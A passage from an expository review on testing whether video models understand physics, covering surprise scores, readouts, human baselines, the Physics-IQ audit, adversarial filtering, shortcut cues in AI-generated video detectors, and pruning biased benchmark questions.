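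Motion can't be the only influence on a model's prediction error. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that repeating one frame of a Physion++ video can produce a higher error than the original video, even though nothing moves, perhaps because frozen clips are unlike the models' training videos. Changing the colours throughout a clip can lower the error. In other simulated videos, impossible events sometimes produced less error than possible ones, and a fixed error threshold for calling a video impossible wrongly flagged many possible ones.

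Researchers still use surprise scores, and some add comparisons. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tests a new model on videos in which an object suddenly jumps to another place or changes colour. The model's surprise was consistently higher for the jumps than for undisturbed videos. The colour change is a useful comparison because a model might react to any abrupt change in the picture. However, the choice of which events count as physical violations is partly up to the researchers. *LeWorldModel* treats a sudden colour change as merely visual, while Garrido and colleagues treat it as a violation.

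### Information that the surprise score misses

A model's features may contain information about the violation even when its surprise accuracy is low. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026) looks for this information by training readouts on 151 labelled IntPhys 2 scenes and testing them on 51 others.

A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the features, averaged over the whole clip. A small neural network can combine those averages in more complicated ways. An attentive readout receives the features for each place and time separately, so it can relate different moments of the clip. The study counts a scene as correct only if both possible videos get a higher plausibility score than both impossible ones, which a random ranking would achieve one time in six, or 16.7%. These are the best results from several depths in each model, in per cent:

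| Model | Linear | Small network | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

The ranking of the models is uncertain because there are only 51 test scenes, but all the models score far above 16.7%. These scores aren't comparable with the pair accuracies for IntPhys 2, because the scoring is stricter and the readouts were trained on labelled examples. Accuracy on individual videos gives a better idea of the gap between the readouts and the surprise scores. In one run, V-JEPA's attentive readout classified 78.9% of the test videos correctly, whereas using the surprise score of a V-JEPA of about the same size to identify the impossible video was correct in only 53.8% of pairs.

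A readout could learn a shortcut itself, so the study includes several controls. With randomly assigned training labels, the attentive readouts scored between 8% and 20%, which suggests that flexibility alone doesn't let them do well. Replacing each test clip with one repeated frame lowered their scores by 35 to 61 points. Shuffling the frames lowered most scores by 16 to 27 points but made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1. The researchers think this performance may rest on cues that don't depend on order. Such cues aren't always shortcuts. If a cube turns into a ball behind a cloth, the frames show both shapes whatever their order, which is enough to tell that something impossible happened.

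A readout learns from its labels which features matter and can ignore the rest, whereas the surprise score adds up the errors on all features, so errors about lighting, texture or motion can hide a violation that affects only a few. Depth in the network may also matter. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trained linear readouts on the original IntPhys and found that possible and impossible videos became distinguishable about a third of the way through the encoder. Accuracy was highest in the middle third and declined towards the output, where V-JEPA's surprise score is measured. On IntPhys 2, however, some of the best readouts used the final layer.

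A successful readout doesn't show that the model uses the information. Kim and colleagues' model, for example, made little use of the speed information in its features. To test whether V-JEPA uses the information a readout finds, researchers could remove it from the features and check whether the model's predictions get worse at the moment a hidden object should reappear.

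## Why a low score need not mean a shortcut

A model might answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly on ordinary videos but only 55% on adversarial ones, in which its usual cue points to the wrong answer. A model that partly relied on the cue would show a drop like this. But the score could also fall because the adversarial videos are harder in other ways, because they don't show enough to answer the questions, because the model never received the frames it needed, or because someone chose videos that this model had already failed on. Researchers can test each of these explanations.

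### Videos that people also get wrong

The simplest check is to show people the same videos. If people score 95% on the adversarial videos, the videos contain enough evidence, and the model's 55% reflects a weakness in the model, though not necessarily a shortcut. If people score 60%, the model may be no worse than they are, because its score on 200 videos has a margin of error of about seven points. And if those people score 95% on the ordinary videos, their accuracy drops by 35 points, as the model's does, so difficulty alone could explain the model's drop.

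Accuracy can average 60% even when it varies widely between videos. Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) made 150 test videos for each of eight scenarios, such as toppling dominoes and falling cloth, for *Physion*, the predecessor of Physion++. They recruited 100 people per scenario, who each watched the first 1.5 seconds of all 150 videos and predicted whether two marked objects would touch. The objects touched in half of the videos. Average accuracy was 71% after the researchers excluded 112 people who failed attention checks.

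On 68% of the videos, more than two thirds of people answered correctly, but on 10% of them, fewer than a third did. If everyone had been guessing, only about one video in a thousand would have had such a low score, so people were reliably wrong about some videos.

Bear and colleagues call videos "adversarial" if people scored significantly below chance on them, although nobody designed the videos to mislead. In many of them, important objects are hidden, or a slight change in the starting positions would have reversed the outcome. People may have judged correctly how most similar scenes would end, but the one they saw ended differently.

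A model that fails on videos that people also get wrong may have no shortcut. To reduce this problem, a researcher can score the model separately on the videos that most people get right. Suppose people score 60% on the adversarial videos overall, with 85% on one half and 35% on the other. A model that scores 55% on both halves does much worse than people on the first half, and the difficulty of the second half doesn't explain that gap.

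Human scores are an imperfect measure of difficulty. DPI-Net, which receives the exact positions of objects, matched people's average accuracy in *Physion*, but its predictions on the adversarial videos did not correlate with people's predictions. So some outcomes that people can't predict can be predicted with better information.

People also struggle when the important event happens out of sight. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, the paper on the original IntPhys videos, had 540 online participants rate how plausible the videos were. These were their error rates:

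| Property that the impossible video violates | Change in plain view | Change behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects don't appear or vanish | 18% | 30% |
| Objects keep their shape | 22% | 30% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | 28% | 47% |

People were wrong slightly more than half the time on videos in which a moving object's path was interrupted behind a screen, about as often as if they had guessed. So a model's failure on those videos would be little evidence of a shortcut.

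Riochet and colleagues suggest that some human participants may also have used a shortcut, comparing only the number of objects at the start and the end, which would miss an object that vanished and came back. The results give this idea little support. When a moving object appeared or vanished behind a screen, people's error rate was 29% if the change was still there at the end and 30% if it had been undone.

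Only two people saw each video, and each person rated 40 videos in about seven minutes, so more careful viewers might have done better. On the main set of IntPhys 2, people scored 96%, so the models' low scores there can't be explained by the videos being hard for people.

### Outcomes chosen for being unlikely

When a model has to predict what happens next, the choice of test videos can make a good predictor score badly. If 100 precarious towers look equally likely to fall, and 80 stay up while 20 collapse, the best prediction for each is that it will stand, which is right 80% of the time. But if researchers keep only the 20 collapses because they are surprising, a model that makes the best prediction scores 0%, and one that always predicts collapse scores 100%.

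Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the public often evaluates forecasts only after an extreme event, which makes skilful forecasters look bad. Forecasters who expect such an evaluation have a reason to exaggerate the probability of extreme events (*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, 2023). The problem also affects comparisons of AI weather models, because looking only at the extremes that occurred does not penalise false alarms (*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, 2026).

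Researchers can fix this in video tests by adding clips that begin the same way but end as usual, so that usual and surprising endings appear in their natural proportions. If 80 of 100 towers stay standing, a model that predicts "stands" for all of them then scores 80%. Researchers can also avoid the problem by showing the ending and asking what happened, as in BlackSwanSuite's Reporter task.

### Filming every experiment twice

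Unpredictability is a particular problem in tests of video generators, because a generated video can be physically correct and still differ from the recording used to score it. Motamed, Culp and colleagues tried to allow for this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* by filming every experiment twice.

Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 experiments filmed from three angles, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives either up to three seconds of video or a single frame, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. For three of the four measures, software marks the places where something moves in the generated and real videos, then calculates

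overlap = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in either.

One of these measures ignores timing, a second compares the videos frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement there is in each place. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels.

Two recordings of the same real experiment had an average overlap of only 0.68 when timing was ignored and 0.54 when they were compared frame by frame. A generator that reproduced the physics perfectly would probably do no better, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the scores to give a pair of real recordings 100%. The best of the eight models they tested scored 29.5%.

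Some of the generated videos might have been plausible continuations that differed from the recordings. To test this, the researchers showed people real and generated clips side by side, slightly blurred to make differences in picture quality less obvious, and asked which was more physically plausible. For six of the models, people chose the real clip in all 25 comparisons. For the other two, they chose the generated clip in one and two comparisons. The low scores therefore reflected errors that people could see, at least in that generation of models.

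But parts of the scores had nothing to do with physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026), Rädsch, Asano and colleagues audited the benchmark, with two of its creators as advisers, and found three kinds of problem.

A model can score low because the description it was given is unclear. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had descriptions that were wrong, vague or incomplete. In one of these videos, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description didn't indicate the ball's speed, and in one generated video the ball stopped. The new version states that the ball hits the duck, so the model only has to work out what happens next. Rädsch and colleagues also adapted the descriptions to each model's recommended format, with instructions to keep the camera still and show only the described objects and actions.

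In 59 videos, the software counted movement that was not part of the physical effect, such as the motion of a tool that had just released an object. A model could lose points for failing to predict when the tool would move, so the researchers froze those parts of the recordings.

**A shared ceiling.** The original score divides a model's average overlap by the average overlap between real recordings. Suppose two recordings of one experiment overlap by 0.9 and two recordings of a more chaotic one by 0.3. A model that matches the first as well as a second recording would, but has no overlap on the other, gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. A model that succeeds only on the chaotic experiment gets 25%. The new score sets a separate ceiling for each video, so both models get 50%. For each video, it averages four numbers, each capped at 1: the three values of

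model's overlap / overlap between the real recordings

and, for the pixel measure,

pixel error between the real recordings / model's pixel error.

Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer models, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Original test | Original scoring, new descriptions | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
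| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |

The corrections changed the order of four of the 15 pairs of models. The new formula raised every score but did not affect the ranking, so the changes in order came from the descriptions and the removal of irrelevant movement. Wan 2.2 lost the most when the researchers removed that movement, which suggests part of its original lead was unrelated to physics.

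OpenAI's Sora 2 doubled its score when it received better descriptions, largely because it moved the camera less. A researcher who saw only the original score might have attributed it to a poor grasp of physics. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 42.8% in a single run in October 2025 but only 12.7% by April 2026. Its pixel error was also about eight times as high in April, which would fit a camera problem better than a loss of physical knowledge.

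No model scored above 35% even after the corrections, so these measurement errors don't explain the whole gap. But the ceiling may be too high for models that receive only one frame. In both real recordings of a rolling ball, the ball starts at nearly the same speed, which a still frame doesn't show. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can still penalise a plausible continuation that differs from the recording. Asking people to predict the outcome from the same frame and description would show how much of it is predictable.

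Another model could judge whether a video is plausible without comparing it to a recording, but such judges are not yet reliable. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026), which uses the corrected Physics-IQ score, had three vision-language models choose the most plausible of several generated videos. Giving them more videos to choose from did not consistently improve the physics of the ones they chose.

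### Evidence that never reaches the answer

A model may not receive the decisive evidence in a video. In tests by Motamed and colleagues, the generator VideoPoet scored 29.5% when given several frames and 20.3% when given one, while the generator Lumiere scored 23.0% and 19.0%. Several frames can show speed and direction, so missing information probably explains at least part of the drop with one frame.

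Low resolution has a similar effect. Riochet and colleagues' networks received frames of 64 by 64 pixels, about a twentieth of the pixels in the original 288 by 288 videos. This could make a small object's shape hard to recognise. The networks also predicted only five frames ahead, or a third of a second, while objects usually stayed hidden for longer. One network made errors on 9% of the tests in which an object appeared or vanished in plain view, but on 49% when this happened behind a screen.

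Riochet and colleagues attribute the failure to the short prediction span. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network's error on hidden changes was 52% when they trained it to predict 35 frames ahead.

The same approach works for other obstacles. If a researcher suspects that a model missed a brief event, they can give it more frames around that event or enlarge the relevant part of the picture. If accuracy recovers, the model probably failed at first because it lacked the evidence. If it doesn't, the model may have been unable to use the evidence, or another obstacle may remain. Extra frames can also lower accuracy, as the TimeBlind results showed, so it is better to add them only around the decisive event.

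A readout can also miss information that the model's features contain if it has too few labelled examples to learn from. Bear and colleagues trained readouts on 1,000 labelled videos per scenario, whereas Physion++ provides 192 per property. A researcher can check whether a readout had too few examples by retraining it on half of them. If its accuracy falls noticeably, more examples would probably have improved the original score.

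Bear and colleagues ran three other comparisons that help to locate a failure:

- They gave the readout features from the whole video, including the outcome. The image-based models' accuracy rose by about nine points, so their features and readouts could register contact to some extent.
- They gave the readout the models' predicted features for the rest of the video as well as the features of the opening. This was no better than using the opening alone, so the models' predictions weren't helping.
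- They replaced the images with the exact positions of the objects. DPI-Net then reached roughly human accuracy, so a network could learn to predict the outcomes when it didn't have to extract the objects' positions from images.

These results suggest that the image-based models mainly lacked a good enough representation of the objects. A model can have that weakness without using a shortcut. Bear and colleagues leave open whether the models' correct answers came from shortcut cues or from useful physical information, such as the objects' positions and shapes.

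### Videos chosen because a model failed

Some researchers make a test harder by keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and make their errors independently. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, that model scores 0% when it repeats its answers. The second still scores about 90%, although the two models were equally accurate on the full test. A model closely related to the first would probably do badly too, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

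Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with four text datasets and 18 language models. They used a filter called AFLite, which works in rounds:

1. A chosen model, called the adversary, converts each item into features.
2. The researchers train many simple classifiers on those features, each with a different random part of the training data.
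3. They remove the test items that most of these classifiers answer correctly.
4. They repeat the process until a round removes few items.

Filtering lowered scores for nearly all models, and stronger adversaries generally lowered them more. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and chance was about 33%. Models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, partly because the remaining scores were so close that a few items could alter the order.

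The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may have no clear right answer, so a model can lose points for a reasonable answer. Phang and colleagues found similar problems in smaller experiments with two datasets whose writers had tried to fool a particular model.

The evidence for video is weaker. Of the four commercial models tested on the harder part of RTime-QA, the two whose failures were used to help select the pairs scored lowest and highest, so this use did not consistently lower a model's score. The selection did not use the models' answers to the full videos, which may have reduced the effect.

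Researchers can avoid this bias by defining the adversarial items without looking at any model's answers, as Fuchs and colleagues did with their block towers. If they have already used a model to find difficult videos, they can film new ones with the same design and retest the model. A much higher score on the new videos would mean that selection caused part of the original failure.

### Control videos of equal difficulty

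The most direct way to separate a shortcut from difficulty is to make control videos that are as hard as the adversarial ones, but in which the cue points to the right answer. In the example at the start of this section, the model scored 90% on ordinary videos, but those may have been easier in several ways. Suppose that on the harder videos it follows the real evidence in a share *e* of cases, follows the cue in a share *c*, and guesses between two options in the rest. Its scores are then

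control score = *e* + *c* + (1 − *e* − *c*)/2

adversarial score = *e* + (1 − *e* − *c*)/2.

The difference between the scores is *c*, and their sum is 1 + *e*. An adversarial score of 55% can therefore mean quite different things:

| Control score | Follows the evidence | Follows the cue | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 70% | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| 55% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If the model scores 90% on the controls, the extra difficulty didn't lower its score, and the cue accounts for the whole 35-point drop. If it scores 70%, difficulty accounts for 20 points and the cue for 15. If it scores 55%, the cue made no difference, and the adversarial videos were too hard for it. Real models may not fit these three cases exactly, but the gap between the control and adversarial scores is still a much better measure of reliance on the cue than the original drop.

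A small test can miss a moderate effect. With 200 videos of each kind, the difference between two scores near 55% has a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 2,100 videos of each kind.

The cue must also be as easy to see in the control videos as in the adversarial ones. If a researcher darkens the controls to make them harder, for example, a colour cue may disappear along with the real evidence. The model would then score 55% on the controls even if it usually relied on colour.

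Using human accuracy to match the difficulty of adversarial and control videos is risky, because people may use the cue too. If they score 60% on the adversarial videos and 85% on controls that are physically just as hard, the cue is probably misleading them. It is safer to match the videos on what makes the evidence hard to follow, such as how long an object stays hidden or how close a tower is to tipping over.

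Researchers can also measure difficulty with a model that had no reason to learn the cue, such as the network that Fuchs and colleagues trained on a balanced set of towers. The drop in that model's accuracy from ordinary to adversarial videos gives an estimate of how far a score falls because of difficulty alone.

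## Why a high score need not mean the shortcut is gone

A model that scores 90% on adversarial videos is probably not relying on the cue that their designer set out to defeat, but it may be relying on another one. In Feint6K, for example, a model has to choose a video's true caption from six that mention the same objects but different actions, so recognising the objects doesn't help. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the videos come from the web, where some objects and actions go together much more often than others, and that models may exploit this. The annotators had to invent actions that don't occur in the video, and some of these, such as kicking a snowman or dropping a watermelon, are rarely filmed. A model could reject such captions because they are unlikely, without following the motion. When annotators ran short of ideas, they also tended to use "jump", "climb" and "laugh",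 so a model trained on similar captions could learn to avoid those words.

Ma and colleagues suggest generating or editing videos to address this bias. This would allow rarer combinations of objects and actions, but it can introduce new cues, because edited and generated videos often differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to the action.

### Answering the opposite of the cue

A test with only surprising outcomes has its own regularity, as the reversed bird pictures did. If each question has two options and the usual cue points to the wrong one in 90% of the videos, a model can score 90% by always choosing against the cue.

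Mixing in ordinary videos as controls removes this gain. If the cue is right in 90% of the controls, and the controls make up half the test, these are the expected scores:

| Rule | Surprising videos only | Half surprising, half ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 10% | 50% |
| Gives the opposite answer | 90% | 50% |
| Follows the evidence, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

A model that uses the reversed rule scores higher than one that follows the evidence when the test contains only surprising videos. Fuchs and colleagues' tower test avoided this problem by including equal numbers of easy and hard towers.

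A model with no previous exposure to this kind of test is unlikely to reverse the cue consistently. It could learn the reversal from similar training videos or from examples in the prompt, and a readout could learn it from labelled test videos.

The same problem affects yes-or-no questions if one answer is usually right. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report human movements that are absent from a video. It includes questions in both directions to reduce the effect of a tendency to answer yes.

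Control videos help only if a model can't tell them from the surprising ones. Suppose it identifies the type of video correctly in a share *t* of cases, then follows the cue in videos it takes for controls and reverses it in the others. Its score on the mixed test is

90% × *t* + 10% × (1 − *t*).

If *t* is 80%, the score is 74%, even though the model hasn't used the real evidence. This could happen if a researcher edits the adversarial videos but not the controls. The controls should go through the same editing. For instance, if the adversarial videos show people cut out and placed on unrelated backgrounds, the controls could show people cut out and placed on backgrounds that suit the action.

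### Traces of how a video was made

Research on detectors of AI-generated video shows that they can score well on benchmarks by recognising traces of how a video was processed, because the real and generated videos in these benchmarks have usually gone through different processing.

Detectors of AI-generated video can also use motion as a shortcut. *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, July 2026) reports tests of four leading motion-based detectors. In the datasets normally used to evaluate them, generated videos tend to have less movement between frames than real ones. On a dataset without that difference, all four detectors did little better than guessing. Their performance also fell sharply when the researchers rebalanced the datasets or applied simple spatial changes to the videos. A detector that uses frequency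 patterns instead of motion remained accurate on every dataset.

Michels and colleagues also attribute a substantial part of the detectors' reported performance to the way they prepare and sample videos. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, describe one example. The detector ReStraV samples 24 frames from two seconds of video. If a clip has fewer than 12 frames per second, or lasts less than two seconds, ReStraV repeats frames. In the GenVidBench benchmark, most of the generated clips have 8 to 10 frames per second and the real ones have 30, so only generated clips contain repeats. Michels and colleagues found that a single feature that detects repeated frames is almost as accurate as ReStraV.

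Cakiroglu and colleagues converted all the clips to 8 frames per second, so that real clips also contained repeated frames. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated clip higher than a random real one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60, close to the 0.59 its features achieved when distinguishing two collections of real videos. Another detector, WaveRep, fell only from 0.995 to 0.971, so some detectors do detect differences that remain after the conversion.

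Repeated frames can also give away the real videos. In the GenVideo benchmark, the real clips had only 3 frames per second, and the official code for a detector called D3 duplicated their frames to reach 8. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, retested D3 with the original high-frame-rate videos. It also used equal numbers of real and generated clips, because the measure, average precision, tends to be higher when the numbers are unequal. These are D3's scores, where 1 is perfect:

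| | Real clips with duplicated frames | Without duplicated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of real and generated clips | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Equal numbers | 0.97 | 0.78 |

With equal numbers of clips, removing the duplicates lowered the score by 0.19.

The same cue can therefore indicate "generated" in one benchmark and "real" in another. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a classifier on ReStraV features computed from GenVidBench videos. The classifier wrongly flagged 28% of real clips as generated in the collection with 3 frames per second, compared with 3% to 5% in five other collections.

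Standardising the videos removes only the differences that someone has thought of. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) introduces a dataset with standardised bitrate, resolution, frame rate and content, and describes it as "shortcut-free". *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converts every video in its benchmark, AIGVDBench, to one compression format, H.264, to remove a known bias. But Cakiroglu and colleagues could still separate AIGVDBench's real and generated clips with an AUC of 0.997, without looking at the picture. They counted how many frames each compressed video stored whole and how many it stored as changes from nearby frames.

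They then re-encoded every clip with the same settings and compared stretches of equal length. On three of the four benchmarks they tested, the frame-type counts still gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.63, because the compression software assigns frame types according to the content. The cue disappeared only when they imposed a fixed pattern of frame types and dropped clips shorter than two seconds. Models that receive only the decoded pictures can't count frame types, but they can detect repeated frames or differences in picture quality. *Real Data Lies* reports a consistent quality gap between real and generated training videos, which makes detectors appear to generalise when the real test videos are similar to the real training videos.

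The amount of motion doesn't explain every result. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose generated clips that moved about as much as the real ones, and no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.016. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) reports a similar check on a detector that uses motion data from compressed files. For videos from one generator, its AUC was 0.90 before matching and 0.91 after. This second study doesn't rule out another shortcut. Whether motion is a shortcut evidently depends on the detector and the dataset, so a test maker has to check each time.

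Anyone building adversarial videos can run a similar check by training a small classifier to tell them from the controls using only single frames or file data. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ in some way that a model could exploit.

### Training on the same kind of question

A model can also do well because it has trained on the test. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), a study of whether models can infer unfamiliar physical rules from examples, notes that a model trained on the benchmark's own items may answer from that training instead of inferring the rule. Published test videos can also enter training data by accident. Keeping some test videos private, as Bordes and colleagues did with part of IntPhys 2, prevents a model from memorising them.

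Keeping test videos out of the training set doesn't prevent a model from learning the patterns they share with other videos. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this on VSI-Bench, which asks about the objects and layout of rooms shown in videos. They generated 10,000 training questions from the benchmark's templates, using scenes from the training portions of the same source datasets and none of VSI-Bench's own test questions. After training on these questions, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 20.4 points higher on VSI-Bench with the video and 18.8 points higher without it, so it could have learned much of this from the text alone. VSI-Bench isn't an adversarial test, but questions written from templates are common in adversarial tests too.

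Training on one kind of adversarial video may also improve performance only on that kind. For example, Li and colleagues' StillMix method helped much more on artificial clips that resembled its training videos than on real videos of actions in unusual places. *VGI-Bench* (2026) reports uneven gains from training a video generator on artificial reasoning tasks. The researchers attribute the gains to the generator producing more controlled videos that broke fewer rules, with little improvement in its basic spatial or logical ability. They conclude that transfer depends on which task structures the training data covers.

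Still images provide similar evidence. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), models trained either to judge whether block towers would stand or to answer questions about cause and effect in block pyramids did badly on the other task. Models trained on a mixture did well on both.

Other results suggest that some training does transfer. *PhysEvolve* (2026) trained a model only on simulations of rigid objects, then tested it on cloth, liquids, ropes and soft objects. The model's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 51.6% on questions about what would happen if an object were removed. *RO-Bench* (2025) reports that training on 1,328 edited videos and their originals improved a model's results on the benchmark's edited test videos and on MVBench, a general benchmark. The improvement on MVBench is more convincing because traces of editing would not help there. But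 the researchers describe this training data as richer and more diverse than the unedited videos they used for comparison, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

A new adversarial test with a different design can help distinguish narrow learning from broader improvement. If training on reversed videos raises a model's scores on other reversed videos but not on videos of staged actions that fail, the model has probably learned something specific to reversal.

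### Training a model on the test to find its shortcuts

Benchmark designers can look for patterns in a test set before anyone uses it. Brown and colleagues propose training a text-only model on part of the test and checking how well it predicts the remaining answers. This reveals patterns that the text-only baseline can miss, because a model that hasn't been trained on the test may not know, for instance, that the answer to one type of question is usually "three".

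Their procedure for finding and removing such questions works as follows:

1. Split the test questions into several parts, usually five. Train a model on the questions and answers in all but one part, without the videos, and have it answer the questions in the remaining part. Repeat this for each part, so that every question gets an answer from a model that did not train on it.
2. Give each question a bias score, *s*(*x*), equal to the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
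3. Stop if the highest score is at or below a chosen threshold, or if the total number of removed questions has reached a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, remove a small batch of questions, mainly those with the highest scores, and return to step 1.

The repetition matters because removing questions changes which answers are common. Suppose a test has 100 identical-looking questions with two options, and the usual answer is right for 80 of them. A text-only model learns to give the usual answer a probability of about 80%. If a designer removes all 80 questions at once, the unusual answer is right for all of the remaining 20, and the reversed rule scores 100%. If the designer removes ten at a time and sets the threshold at 60%, the process stops with 30 usual and 20 unusual answers, so the pattern is much weaker but hasn't reversed.

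Brown and colleagues tested the diagnosis on several benchmarks with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. In the October 2026 revision of the paper, training on the other questions raised the model's text-only score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, a benchmark of still images. The first version, from November 2025, reported gains of 31.4 and 33.3 points, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the test is run. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench both use question templates. The first version reported much smaller gains on two benchmarks without templates, with 8.6 points on MMMU, which has college-level questions about images, and 6.4 points on Video-MME.

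Part of the gain can come from learning which answers are common. In the first version, the untrained model scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench, while a rule that always gave the most frequent answer scored 34.0%. A small gain doesn't mean a benchmark requires vision, either. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model already had, which a text-only baseline detects better than their test does.

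They also used a random forest, a simpler classifier that combines many decision trees, because they could see which features it relied on. On VSI-Bench questions about the size of an object, it scored 61.4% without the video, and the average size of that type of object accounted for nearly all of its predictions. Dishwashers in the dataset averaged 90 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 3, so a model could answer without measuring anything. Ceiling lights were much harder to guess because they averaged 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

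### What pruning removes

Using scores from the random forest, Brown and colleagues removed 937 of 3,056 VSI-Bench questions, according to the first version of the paper. They then compared LLaVA-Video-7B on the original and pruned sets, before and after training on the 10,000 similar questions. The last row of this table follows from the other two if every question counts equally, so its figures are approximate:

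| Questions | Before training, with video | Before training, text only | After training, with video | After training, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 25.9% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Kept | 31.3% | 20.3% | 48.7% | 32.0% |
| Removed | 49% | 39% | 76% | 73% |

After training, the model scored only about 3 points higher with the video than without it on the removed questions, compared with about 17 points higher on those kept. Pruning therefore removed many questions for which the trained model hardly needed the video. It also widened the gap between the scores with and without video more than removing the same share of questions at random, so the smaller test size alone doesn't explain the effect. Some patterns remained, since training still raised the text-only score on the pruned set by 11.7 points.

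One objection to pruning is that it can remove useful questions. Before training, the video added about 10 points to the model's score on the removed questions and 11 points on the others. The removed questions could therefore still show whether the model used the video, and they became poor measures only once it had learned the pattern. A question about the size of a dishwasher is reasonable even if someone who knows the usual size can guess the answer. Removing every such question can leave a test with too many unusual objects, which would misrepresent how well a model does in ordinary rooms.

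Rewriting questions or adding new videos can preserve more of the test than pruning does. Brown and colleagues suggest including objects of the same type that vary more in size. For dishwashers, a designer could also ask how far one is from the sink, which a model can't infer from a dishwasher's usual size. Brown and colleagues chose pruning partly because rewritten questions can introduce new biases, so a designer who rewrites questions would need to repeat the diagnosis.

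Pruning also removes only the shortcuts that the diagnostic model can learn. A text-only model can't detect that the camera shakes before every accident, and a small model may miss wording patterns that a larger one would exploit. A designer could look for visual cues by repeating the procedure with a model that receives single frames, or one that receives only the amount of movement in each clip. The second model's results need more careful interpretation, because the amount of movement is sometimes part of the right answer.

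In a test built from matched pairs, the split between training and held-out parts also affects the score. If one video of a pair is in the training part and its partner is in the held-out part, a text-only model that memorises the first video's answer will get the second wrong and may score well below 50%. A model that learned to give the opposite of the memorised answer could score close to 100% without seeing either video. Keeping both videos of each pair in the same part prevents both problems.
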